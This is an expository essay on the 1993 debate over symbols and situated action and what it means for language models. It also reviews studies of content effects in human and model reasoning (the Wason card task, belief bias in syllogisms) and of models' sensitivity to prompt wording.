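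Clancey (1993) based a much longer reply on a similar distinction. In *Situated Action*, which has the same main title as the article it criticises, he calls the symbolic approach a category error. People write sentences and draw maps, then look at them again and decide what they mean. He calls these first-person representations. A scientist can also describe a state of someone's brain as standing for something, but that person never reads the brain state. He calls this a third-person representation. Vera and Simon had said that the information in DNA is symbolic. Clancey replied that a biologist can read DNA as a code, but the organism does not interpret it as meaning anything. If "symbol" covers both cases, then vending machines, cats and people are all symbol systems, and he asked what the term would then explain.

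He also rejected the view of knowledge as an indexed encyclopedia. A year earlier, in *Representations of Knowing*, Clancey (1992) had called this the storehouse view, in which learning is like putting tools in a shed. Two critics had objected that few cognitive scientists took the view literally, so he collected quotations from people who did. For example, Newell and Simon had confessed in 1972 to "a strong premonition" that the organisation of human thought closely resembles a set of productions.

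Clancey's own account of memory draws on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. He proposed that when people remember something, the brain reactivates groups of neurons that worked together before and combines them to fit what the person is doing now. The result is always new, rather than a stored description that the brain retrieves. Perception and movement shape each other at the same time, and every act of seeing or speaking involves some learning. He presented these ideas as highly simplified hypotheses.

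Clancey accepted that people make plans and talk silently to themselves, but he saw these as activities that take time, much as a writer drafts a paragraph, rereads it and changes it. Suchman (1993) wrote her own short response, and Clancey defended her along the same lines. He read her as explaining how people use plans, not as claiming that plans are useless. In his view, working out what a plan means in the current situation is part of the action, not a hidden step between seeing and moving. He also thought the Tower of Hanoi programs missed the point. He argued that people are situated whichever method they use, because of how their brains work, and that the second program does not learn.

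Vera and Simon (1993) answered Clancey in the same issue. Slezak reports that they denied confusing different kinds of symbol and distinguished five kinds, all of which are patterns that denote something. They complained that Clancey offered almost no empirical evidence, and recommended that their critics "get out of the armchair". They said that cognitive science proceeds exactly as biology or physics does.

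The complaint about evidence was fair, since few of Clancey's claims about the brain came with an experiment that could decide between the two views. But the other side's main evidence was a set of programs that behaved somewhat like people. Clancey had already accepted that such programs can describe human behaviour well but denied that they work the way people do, and similar behaviour alone cannot settle that. Slezak adds that the reply to Clancey takes for granted the hardest part of the problem, which is how a pattern in a machine or a brain comes to be about anything. Slezak also found a passage in which Newell explains inner symbols by pointing to books and to the fish as a symbol of Christianity, the same comparison Clancey objected to.

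### Weights and Clancey's account of memory

Nobody in the 1993 exchange discussed language models, so applying its definitions to them goes beyond what either side said. The closest case was a neural network in Navlab, a driverless vehicle. The network, trained on camera images and a human driver's steering, kept the vehicle on the road, and a separate planner with a map took over when it had to turn towards its destination. Vera and Simon wrote in a footnote that they believed the network was symbolic, but gave no argument for this. Clancey thought it was clearly a different kind of mechanism from those Newell and Simon had described.

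A language model's weights resemble his account of memory in some respects. The same weights contribute to answers on many subjects, with no separate entry for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The model constructs each response afresh from the question and the rest of the context window. The weights also hold the model's knowledge and determine how it uses that knowledge, whereas in a physical symbol system, separate processes operate on symbols in memory.

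This makes it hard to say what would correspond to Simon's ant. Vera and Simon describe the contents of memory as half of the context of behaviour and the environment as the other half. If the weights count as memory, all that remains of the ant is a general procedure for multiplying and adding numbers, which few people would call intelligent. If the weights are part of the ant, the ant is enormously complicated, and Simon's suggestion that the thinker is simple does not apply.

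In other respects, the weights are the opposite of the brain structures Clancey described. He pointed out that people can store a written sentence, retrieve it unchanged and give it to someone else, but cannot do this with the structures in their brains. Engineers routinely do this with weights. He also held that a brain never forms exactly the same structure twice and that learning accompanies every thought. The weights stay the same in ordinary use, and what a model learns during a conversation is lost when the context window is cleared, unless the harness saves it.

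In *Representations of Knowing*, Clancey describes thinking about a talk while on a hike and writing his ideas on a piece of paper in his pocket so he wouldn't forget them. He took this as a reason to think that people store representations mainly outside their heads. A model that reads its notes from an earlier session does something similar, although saved notes do not make its weights any more like a brain, and a person also learns from writing notes.

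Clancey objected that most neural networks of his day took linguistic symbols as their lowest level of input, leaving out the perception and movement from which he thought language develops. This criticism applies directly to a model trained only on text, because its tokens are linguistic symbols. Training on images as well as text meets part of the objection, but it still does not involve the mutual adjustment of seeing and moving that he described.

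Reasoning traces fit Clancey's account better than weights do. The model uses each line it writes to produce the next, so its deliberation happens in visible steps. In Jo's car-wash experiment, the correctness of the answer correlated with whether the line about the task mentioned the car or the person. But a reasoning trace is also a string of stored words that a system uses to produce more words, which makes it a very clear example of symbol processing as Vera and Simon understood it. To resist that conclusion, Clancey would have to argue that the model does not interpret what it has written the way a person does.

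### Learned vectors as symbols

A token easily meets the test for a symbol because it is a discrete unit that software can compare with any other. The learned vector, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model and changes with the surrounding text, is harder to classify.

Attention compares vectors by computing a query q from the current token's vector and a key k from the vector of each token the model can draw on. For each key, the model then calculates q · k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q_d k_d. The larger this number is compared with the others, the more the corresponding token influences the result. This gives a degree of match, whereas Vera and Simon's definition requires that patterns be judged alike or different. But they did not apply that requirement strictly to Brooks's robots, whose sonar readings were also numbers that the robot added up before acting, so a learned vector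 meets the requirement by the same standard.

A language model's vectors also designate things, at least in Vera and Simon's sense. The vector for "Paris" makes words such as "France" more likely, and Vera and Simon allowed symbols to designate other symbols. The vector for "bat" changes with the context, but they also accepted "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" as a symbol, even though the bee it refers to depends on the situation. Whether the vectors give access to objects outside the model depends on the harness. In a harness that can carry out commands, the vectors for a file name can lead to that file being opened or deleted. Without one, they can only lead to more text, which someone else has to act on.

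Under the definition given by Vera and Simon, two of the strongest critics of situated action, what an inner state can designate depends partly on what it is connected to. They make the same point when they write that perception and movement give symbols their meaning. This is much weaker than the constitution claim, because a symbol can get its meaning from the world while all the reasoning takes place inside the system.

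Defining "symbol" this broadly can make the claim that intelligence requires symbols nearly empty. If every inner state that tracks something and guides behaviour is a symbol, then only an intelligent system without any such states could refute the claim. Vera and Simon noted that nobody had ever described such a system, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Language models fit the claim in this form, but almost any working machine would too, so their success adds very little support for it.

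Vera and Simon state a stricter version of the hypothesis in their conclusion. It requires a system to handle patterns of any variety and complexity, build complex structures from them, and store and modify these structures in memory. Brooks's robots do not meet this condition because they discarded information as soon as they had used it, yet Vera and Simon called them "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". They applied a looser standard when classifying their opponents' machines as symbolic than when stating what intelligence requires.

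LibreTexts describes two ways of tightening the definition. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn held that merely pointing to an object is not enough, because a state can pick something out without representing any of its features. The vector for "Paris" does more than point, since it carries information about the city that affects the model's answers. Andrew Wells argued in 1996 that a physical symbol system must be a universal computer, able in principle to carry out any computation. A language model computing a single token does not qualify, because it goes through a fixed number of layers. The same model in a harness that lets it write and run programs can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Whether it meets Wells's condition therefore depends on whether "the model" means the weights or the whole product.

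A still stricter version could turn out to be wrong. In this version, symbols must be separate units, and intelligence requires rules that combine them in the same way whatever they stand for. Nobody wrote such rules into language models, so the models' abilities count against this version unless training has produced the rules inside the network. If it has, a model should reason as accurately about invented words as about familiar things when the logic is the same.

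## The same logic in familiar and unfamiliar form

A content effect is a change in reasoning accuracy caused by changing a problem's subject matter while keeping its logical form the same. People show this effect clearly, and the experiments psychologists use to study it can be run on language models with few changes.

### Four cards and a bar

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People often choose D and 3, but the right answer is D and 7. A D with no 3 on the back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D on the back. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break it, since the rule allows other letters to have a 3.

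In another version, each card stands for a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Here it seems obvious to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

Both rules have the form "if p, then q", which fails only when p is true and q is false.

| Visible side | Letters and numbers | Drinks and ages | Turn it over? |
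|---|---|---|---|
| p is true | D | Beer | Yes, q may be false on the back |
| p is false | F | Soda | No |
| q is true | 3 | 25 | No |
| q is false | 7 | 16 | Yes, p may be true on the back |

According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, Wason first gave 128 students a version of the puzzle about vowels and even numbers, and only five solved it. 46% chose the vowel and the even number, and 33% chose the vowel alone. Nautilus reports that when Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people in 1982 to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers, 75% got it right. A mathematical education helps with the vowel-and-number version, but even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of such problems in earlier research cited in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024).

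The two versions share a logical form, but the task is slightly different. With letters, you have to find out whether the rule is true. In the bar, you take the rule as given and look for someone breaking it. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the law but doesn't make it false. This change of task may explain some of the difference in difficulty.

### Why the bar is easier

Concrete objects alone do not explain the improvement. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes a 1972 experiment in which British participants did well with a rule about the postage on sealed and unsealed envelopes, at a time when unsealed mail cost less to send. Griggs and Cox tested Americans on the postage rule and could not reproduce the result.

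Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general patterns for permissions and obligations. Holyoak and Cheng (1995) describe these as knowledge about the kinds of rules authorities make to control what people do. Someone who recognises a permission rule knows to check people doing the restricted thing and people who don't qualify for it, and their cards happen to be the ones that logic requires checking. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993), in *Evoking the Permission Schema*, place such patterns midway between the content-free rules of logic and memories of particular cases. This makes the theory a moderate form of the organisation claim. The skill carries over from rules about bars to rules about libraries and building sites, but not to rules about letters and numbers.

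The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed a narrower mechanism, a specialised ability, shaped by natural selection, to detect cheats who take a benefit without meeting its conditions, such as a drinker under 21. But people also do well with rules about precautions, and a nurse who breaks one by cleaning up blood without gloves is not cheating in this sense. General intelligence seems to matter as well. In 2011, Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues gave 112 people 70 card problems and found that general intelligence predicted scores on the socially familiar problems better than on the arbitrary ones.

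A third group of explanations treats the supposed errors as sensible. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people choose cards that are likely to be informative. Suppose you suspect that a rare mushroom always causes a rare rash. Strictly, only someone who ate it and has no rash could refute this, but questioning everyone without a rash would waste time. It makes more sense to ask the few people with the rash what they ate, which is equivalent to turning over the 3. On this account, people use a strategy that generally works well, but the puzzle was designed to make it fail.

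Language models are relevant to this dispute because they have no built-in cheat detector and no evolutionary history of trading favours. However, they could have learned about permissions from text.

### People and models on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems so that models could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to people and to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. Besides Wason's task, they used syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. From "all students read" and "some people who read write essays", it does not follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be people who aren't students. People often accept this argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some students are professors.

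Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 study, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. Lampinen and colleagues found the bias in their participants and in all five models. People and models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. The syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

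The effect of content depended on the task's difficulty. In a simpler task, people and models read, for example, that puddles are bigger than seas, and had to infer whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. Both nearly always answered correctly, and content made no significant difference to accuracy. On Wason's task, people and three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules, and the other two models showed a weaker difference in the same direction.

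The human participants did no better than chance overall on Wason's task, even when offered a bonus for correct answers. In the preprint of the study, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues looked separately at the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem. This group beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. Extra time therefore came with better reasoning mainly where the content was already helpful, though people who take longer may also differ in other ways.

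Larger models generally did better than people and made different mistakes. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions, whereas models more often picked a card that made the "if" part false. When invented words replaced the nouns, the PaLM 2 models sometimes did as well on Wason's task as they did with realistic rules, but GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, tended to call syllogisms valid whether or not they were.

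These results weaken the argument that content effects require an evolved module, since training on text was enough to produce them, but they do not show that people lack one. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, models may have copied mistakes from human writing. Alternatively, they may have developed the bias for the same reason people did, which is that conclusions that fit what you know are usually right. Testing these two explanations would require models trained on text without the human errors, which the study did not have.

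### Obligations, promises and pizza

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated Wason's task with newer models. They wrote 80 problems with rules of obligation, such as one requiring a nurse to wear gloves if blood is spilled, and 80 with arbitrary rules linking things like odd numbers and capital letters. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Four were reasoning models, which write long traces before answering. A model scored on a problem only if it chose exactly the right cards.

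| Model | Rules of obligation | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 98.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B (reasoning) | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked to reason in writing | 83.8% | 45% |

All nine models did better with obligations than with arbitrary rules. For the reasoning models, the gap was 25 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included solved examples. These are very large effects for models that make almost no mistakes on the easier set. Asking Llama to write out its reasoning improved its answers about obligations but not about arbitrary rules. Writing out the reasoning also widened the gap in three of the other four ordinary models.

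A model that turns over too many cards has understood more of the logic than someone who never looks for a counterexample, although both are scored as wrong. With arbitrary rules, Qwen3-32B always chose the card that made p true, and in 90% of problems it also chose the decisive card that made q false. It must therefore have failed at least 30% of the problems only because it also turned over an unnecessary card. Most of Wason's students left out the decisive card.

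Some errors also depended on wording within a single type of rule. Gpt-oss-20b found the decisive card in 55% of ordinary obligation problems but in 95% of those with "not" in the second half of the rule. Abe and colleagues explain this as matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards a rule names and ignore the negation. If the rule says "not q", the card showing q is the one that can break it, so a model can find it just by matching words.

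The obligation rules were also more familiar and more sensible than the arbitrary ones, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences helped. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this by comparing reasoning about what someone must or may do with reasoning about what is certain or possible, using matching logical patterns. The content of the problems agreed with common sense, contradicted it or was nonsense. Content affected the models' reasoning in both areas, but they were not consistently better at reasoning about obligation. This suggests that much of the gap in the card task comes from familiarity or a sensible link between p and q, though the two studies used different problems.

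People do not always treat "if" as a logician does, which complicates any comparison. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 313 people and 25 models in four languages. In one problem, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, but the lawn has not been mowed. Logically, Paul could still have got the money, but in over 88% of answers to problems of this kind, people said that the promised thing did not happen. In another problem, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John isn't hungry, but in 57% of answers to problems of this kind, people accepted that the pizza was there anyway.

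Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept close to the logical definition and drew neither conclusion. Eight others read nearly every "if" as "only if", which gave the human answer about the lawn and the wrong one about the pizza. Morosi and colleagues scored the usual human interpretation as correct, so a model could lose marks for following the logical definition. Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply copy human reasoning, because people adjusted their reading to the content while most models applied one rule throughout.

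### How models represent validity

A model biased towards believable conclusions might have no separate notion of validity, or it might have one that gets mixed up with plausibility. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside ten models to find out which. They used 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises, with conclusions that were either true or false in the real world. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, the false conclusion that some dogs are cats follows, assuming that canines exist.

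The table gives the accuracy of two models when they answered directly and when they reasoned in writing.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
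| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect as the average advantage of helpful over misleading content. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, helpful content gave an advantage of 39.1 points on valid arguments and 30.5 on invalid ones. The average is 0.348 on a scale where 0 means that content had no influence and 1 means that it determined every answer. Written reasoning reduced the effect to 0.096 for this model and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B.

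To find how a model represents validity, the researchers recorded its internal activity just before it answered. They averaged the activity over arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid, which gave a vector pointing from "invalid" towards "valid". They made a plausibility vector in the same way, from the model's judgements of whether single statements were true.

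The vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The validity vector was much less similar to vectors for two unrelated judgements. Adding the plausibility vector to a model's activity could also change whether the model classified an argument as valid. Models with more similar vectors showed larger content effects.

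This method may be circular. Because the researchers sorted arguments by the model's own answers, a biased model would put more plausible conclusions in its "valid" group, and some plausibility would end up in the validity vector. But when the model reasoned in writing, its answers were nearly free of bias and the overlap was still at least 0.53, so the sorting is unlikely to explain all of it. Written reasoning seems to leave the overlap in place but keep it from affecting the answer.

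The researchers also built vectors that separated validity from plausibility. Applying these vectors reduced the content effect and made the models more accurate. If the models could judge validity only by plausibility, taking plausibility away should have made them less accurate.

### A competition to remove content

In 2026 SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, asked teams to judge syllogisms without being influenced by their content. One sample argument has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and concludes that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Two parts of the competition used English and two used twelve languages. Two of the four parts also required teams to pick out the relevant premises from a longer list.

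Ordinary models still had some difficulty. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) tried three open-weight models with four prompts each. On a sample from the 960 training arguments, accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 89.0%, and the official measure of the content effect from 3.5 to 13.7 points. Asking for written reasoning did not always help. When the prompt included solved examples, adding step-by-step explanations to them raised the effect for Llama 4 Maverick from 3.8 to 10.1 points.

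The best results came from systems that removed the content before judging the logic. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) converted each argument into a standard form, looked it up in a table of the 24 valid ones and got a perfect score on the first English part. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also describes a method that reduces arguments to their structure, in English and other languages. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had a small reasoning model translate sentences into logical formulas and passed them to a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows. On their English validation set, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 95.8%, and the content effect fell from 14.7 to 2.3. When the same model judged the formulas itself, accuracy was only 79.2%, so logical notation alone did not help, perhaps because the formulas still contained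 words such as "computer".

The official measure of the content effect can be misleading because it also counts any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. Akinfaderin and Diallo's theorem prover uses only an argument's logical form, but their system still scored 26.3 on this measure when it relied on the prover alone. The language model translating for the prover made mistakes, which usually turned valid arguments into invalid ones. The system therefore correctly classified 98% of invalid arguments but only about half of the valid ones, with little difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions.

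Small samples inflate the measure too. Kartáč and colleagues worked out what a completely unbiased system with accuracy a would score on average if each of the four groups contained N arguments:

expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a)/(πN))

The test set for the first part had about 48 arguments per group, so a system with 98% accuracy would show an effect of about 2.3 points by chance. Only four submissions had an effect clearly larger than chance would produce, which means most teams in this competition had made the bias too small to detect. Because many of them did this by handing the logic to another program, the result is better evidence of what a harness can do than of what the model inside it can do.

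### Familiar tasks under unusual rules

Another way to test for an abstract skill is to keep the task and change a rule that people normally take for granted. In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. In base nine, there is no digit 9, and a 1 in the second column stands for nine. Adding 7 and 2 gives nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so you write another 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 100. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

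Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 pairs of tasks on this principle. In one pair, a model had to predict the output of a Python program when lists start at position zero, as they normally do, and when they start at one. The researchers also checked that models understood the altered rules, for instance by asking which number comes next in base nine. GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base ten but much less accurate in base nine. Across the tasks, models usually did better than chance under the altered rules but consistently worse than under the normal ones. They also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

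This pattern suggests that the models' learning was partly tied to common cases. It doesn't show that they had only memorised sums, since memorisation alone would not produce right answers in base nine. People would also slow down and make mistakes in base nine, but someone with enough time and paper could apply the rule reliably.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2023) found a similar dependence in *Embers of Autoregression*, using ciphers that move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving by 13 turns "cat" into "png", and moving by 2 turns it into "ecv". Decoding either takes the same steps, but GPT-4 was much better at the first cipher, which is common on the internet, than at the second, which is rare. Its accuracy also depended on the decoded text, falling from 51% when the message was a likely sequence of words to 13% when it was an unlikely one. A human codebreaker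 also uses expectations about language to fill gaps, but here the instructions made guessing unnecessary.

In 2024 the same group repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of the tasks, but unfamiliar rules and unlikely answers still made the tasks harder. When the answer was an unlikely sequence, the model was less accurate and wrote longer reasoning traces.

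These figures come from older models, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures don't show the limits of current models. Still, GPT-4.1's trouble with Jiang and Zhai's invented words for directions shows that newly defined terms could still cause difficulty in 2025.

### What longer reasoning changes

If a gap closes when a model has room to reason, that suggests the model has an abstract skill with a bias, rather than supporting the organisation claim. Most of the gap on syllogisms closed. With written reasoning, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions rose from 60.9% to 92.5%, without any new information or training.

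Studies of how models process syllogisms support the same conclusion. Akinfaderin and Diallo describe earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who traced a chain of steps inside models that links the premises through their shared term, and found that other parts of the network, which carry beliefs about the world, interfere with it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small model on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced real things, and it judged 96.3% of the competition's arguments correctly. That score alone does not show how much the placeholders contributed, but it would be unexpected if the model could not apply logic learned in one form to another.

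Wason's task fits the organisation claim better. The reasoning models in Abe and colleagues' study had ample room to reason but still scored at least 25 points lower with arbitrary rules. A defender of the abstract view can point out that the rules differed in more than familiarity, and that many of the errors involved selecting one card too many. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and it appeared in models that had almost mastered the other half of the test. These were open-weight models from 2025, and the gap may be smaller in the strongest models of late 2026.

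A situated theorist could also question whether the success on syllogisms supports the abstract view. The bias nearly vanished only when the model could write out its reasoning, much as the Delhi school children did well with paper and badly without it. Paper keeps a record outside the child's head, but a reasoning trace is harder to classify. It lies outside the weights, yet the model writes all of it, and it adds no new information about the world. Whether the trace is more like paper or silent thought depends on where one draws the boundary of the model.

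## The same question in different words

Language models often answer a question differently when its wording, spelling or layout changes but its content stays the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including tests of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

Some of the changes are tiny. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a test prompt. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% when the character was "@" and 33.0% when it was "?". Its average over 30 characters was 69.3%, so most of them lowered the score far less than "?" did. In three small open-weight models, scores with the best and worst characters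 were 18 to 29 points apart. A Llama model almost nine times larger than another was no less sensitive to the choice of character.

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how much of the sensitivity is real, and it helps to know this before asking which view of intelligence such results favour.

### Typos, spaces and quotation marks

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. It compared how Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models did on the original and altered versions, in over 1,800 runs. Some alterations introduced typos or stray spaces, dropped common words, or split words or ran them together. Others padded both ends of the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines. Others added text, such as an assigned persona or an emotional appeal. For the rest, GPT-4o reworded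 the question.

The researchers checked that the altered questions still had the same answers. They used GPT-5 to review 2,400 of the questions with damaged words, and it flagged only five as having lost essential information. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can change a question's logic.

The table gives the average loss, in percentage points, from the most harmful alteration of each kind.

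| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

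The study's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers put five quotation marks at each end of the text, the model's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, so it lost about half of its correct answers. The same padding had little effect on GPT-5. Typos hurt every model, but each word had a 50% chance of getting one, a much higher rate than in most people's writing.

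Rewording did the least harm to most models, and it improved the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points. GPT-4o may have made some questions plainer while rewording them. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025), two much smaller models reworded questions for each other, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Those rewordings sometimes added or dropped information, which explains part of the drop. A minority of the changed answers went from wrong to right.

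A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any swap, even between two models with similar scores. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the order most, with average rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 (1 means the same order). Extra spaces around punctuation changed it less, with a correlation of 0.91.

In a separate test on writing computer programs, small changes that damaged words in the prompts reduced Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damage into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", for example, so the programs failed to run even where the intended logic was right.

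Written reasoning removed most of the belief bias in syllogisms but helped much less here, perhaps because a model that misreads a question can reason well about the wrong problem. The three most harmful kinds of word damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned first. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on 100 school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in the problems lowered it to 70%.

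### Dividing variation between questions and wordings

Accuracy varies partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because a model answers the same question differently in different wordings. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard result about variance, scoring each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within each question

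Suppose a model answers two questions in two wordings each.

| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Three of the four answers are right, so the mean is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The questions' averages, 1 and 0.5, each differ from the mean by 0.25, so the questions contribute 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within question A is 0 and within question B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so wording contributes the average of the two, 0.125. The two contributions add up to 0.1875, and wording accounts for two-thirds of it.

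By this measure, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and over a quarter in the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper bounds because they ran each version of a question only once, so wording's share also includes any variation in a model's answers to an identical prompt.

Wording can also account for a large share of a model's variance without greatly reducing its accuracy. If a model answers every question correctly in nine wordings out of ten, it is right 90% of the time, but wording accounts for all of its variance because every question has the same average. Harsher or more numerous alterations to the wording would also increase the share, so it describes a model together with a particular set of alterations.

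### Wrong answers and crude marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. One common method for multiple-choice tests counts the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without checking what the model would write. Other methods search the written answer for a fixed pattern and can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form.

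The researchers gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions for each of six tests. They then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each answer and decide whether it matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 0.28 under the usual marking to 0.005 under the model judge. For four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between versions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

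Careful rules can mark answers as well as a judge can. On a mathematics test where the marking software recognised equivalent expressions, the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. ARC-Challenge was the most favourable of the three multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, better marking raised the correlation for the same four models from 0.15 to 0.50, but their order was still far from stable.

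Marking by probability can also reward familiarity with a phrase rather than knowledge. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* by training one small model on English documents and another on a Spanish translation of them. Each model took a science test in its own language. Under probability marking, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3%, but when they had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

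Janeiro and colleagues address this by offering several phrasings of every option and using the most probable one, which reduces the false gaps between matched models from over 2 points to under 1. Their method also assumes that a model knows a fact if it can recognise it in at least one phrasing. This matches the abstract view, in which the wrong wording can hide a competence. They acknowledge that averaging over the phrasings would instead measure how reliably the model recognises the fact.

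Language models that grade answers can be sensitive to wording too. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five equivalent versions of their grading instructions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement across versions averaged 0.40. People given the same rewordings scored 0.80. The models were more consistent when they had to check an answer against supplied evidence, averaging 0.69.

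This objection to Hua and colleagues is weaker than it might seem. They gave their judge the correct answer to compare with and used the same instructions for every version of a test. The judge's verdicts closely matched those of human markers on a sample, and a second judge produced nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge.

### How far the two studies disagree

Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but left the questions intact, while Romanou and colleagues often damaged the questions. Most of the models in both studies were fairly stable under clean rewording, where the two sets of changes were most alike.

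GPT-5 is the main exception, losing 5.7 points from rewording. It ran with minimal reasoning, which many testers use to cut computing costs, and it might do better with more. The loss also varied so much across the six tests that its plausible range is 0.7 to 12.4 points.

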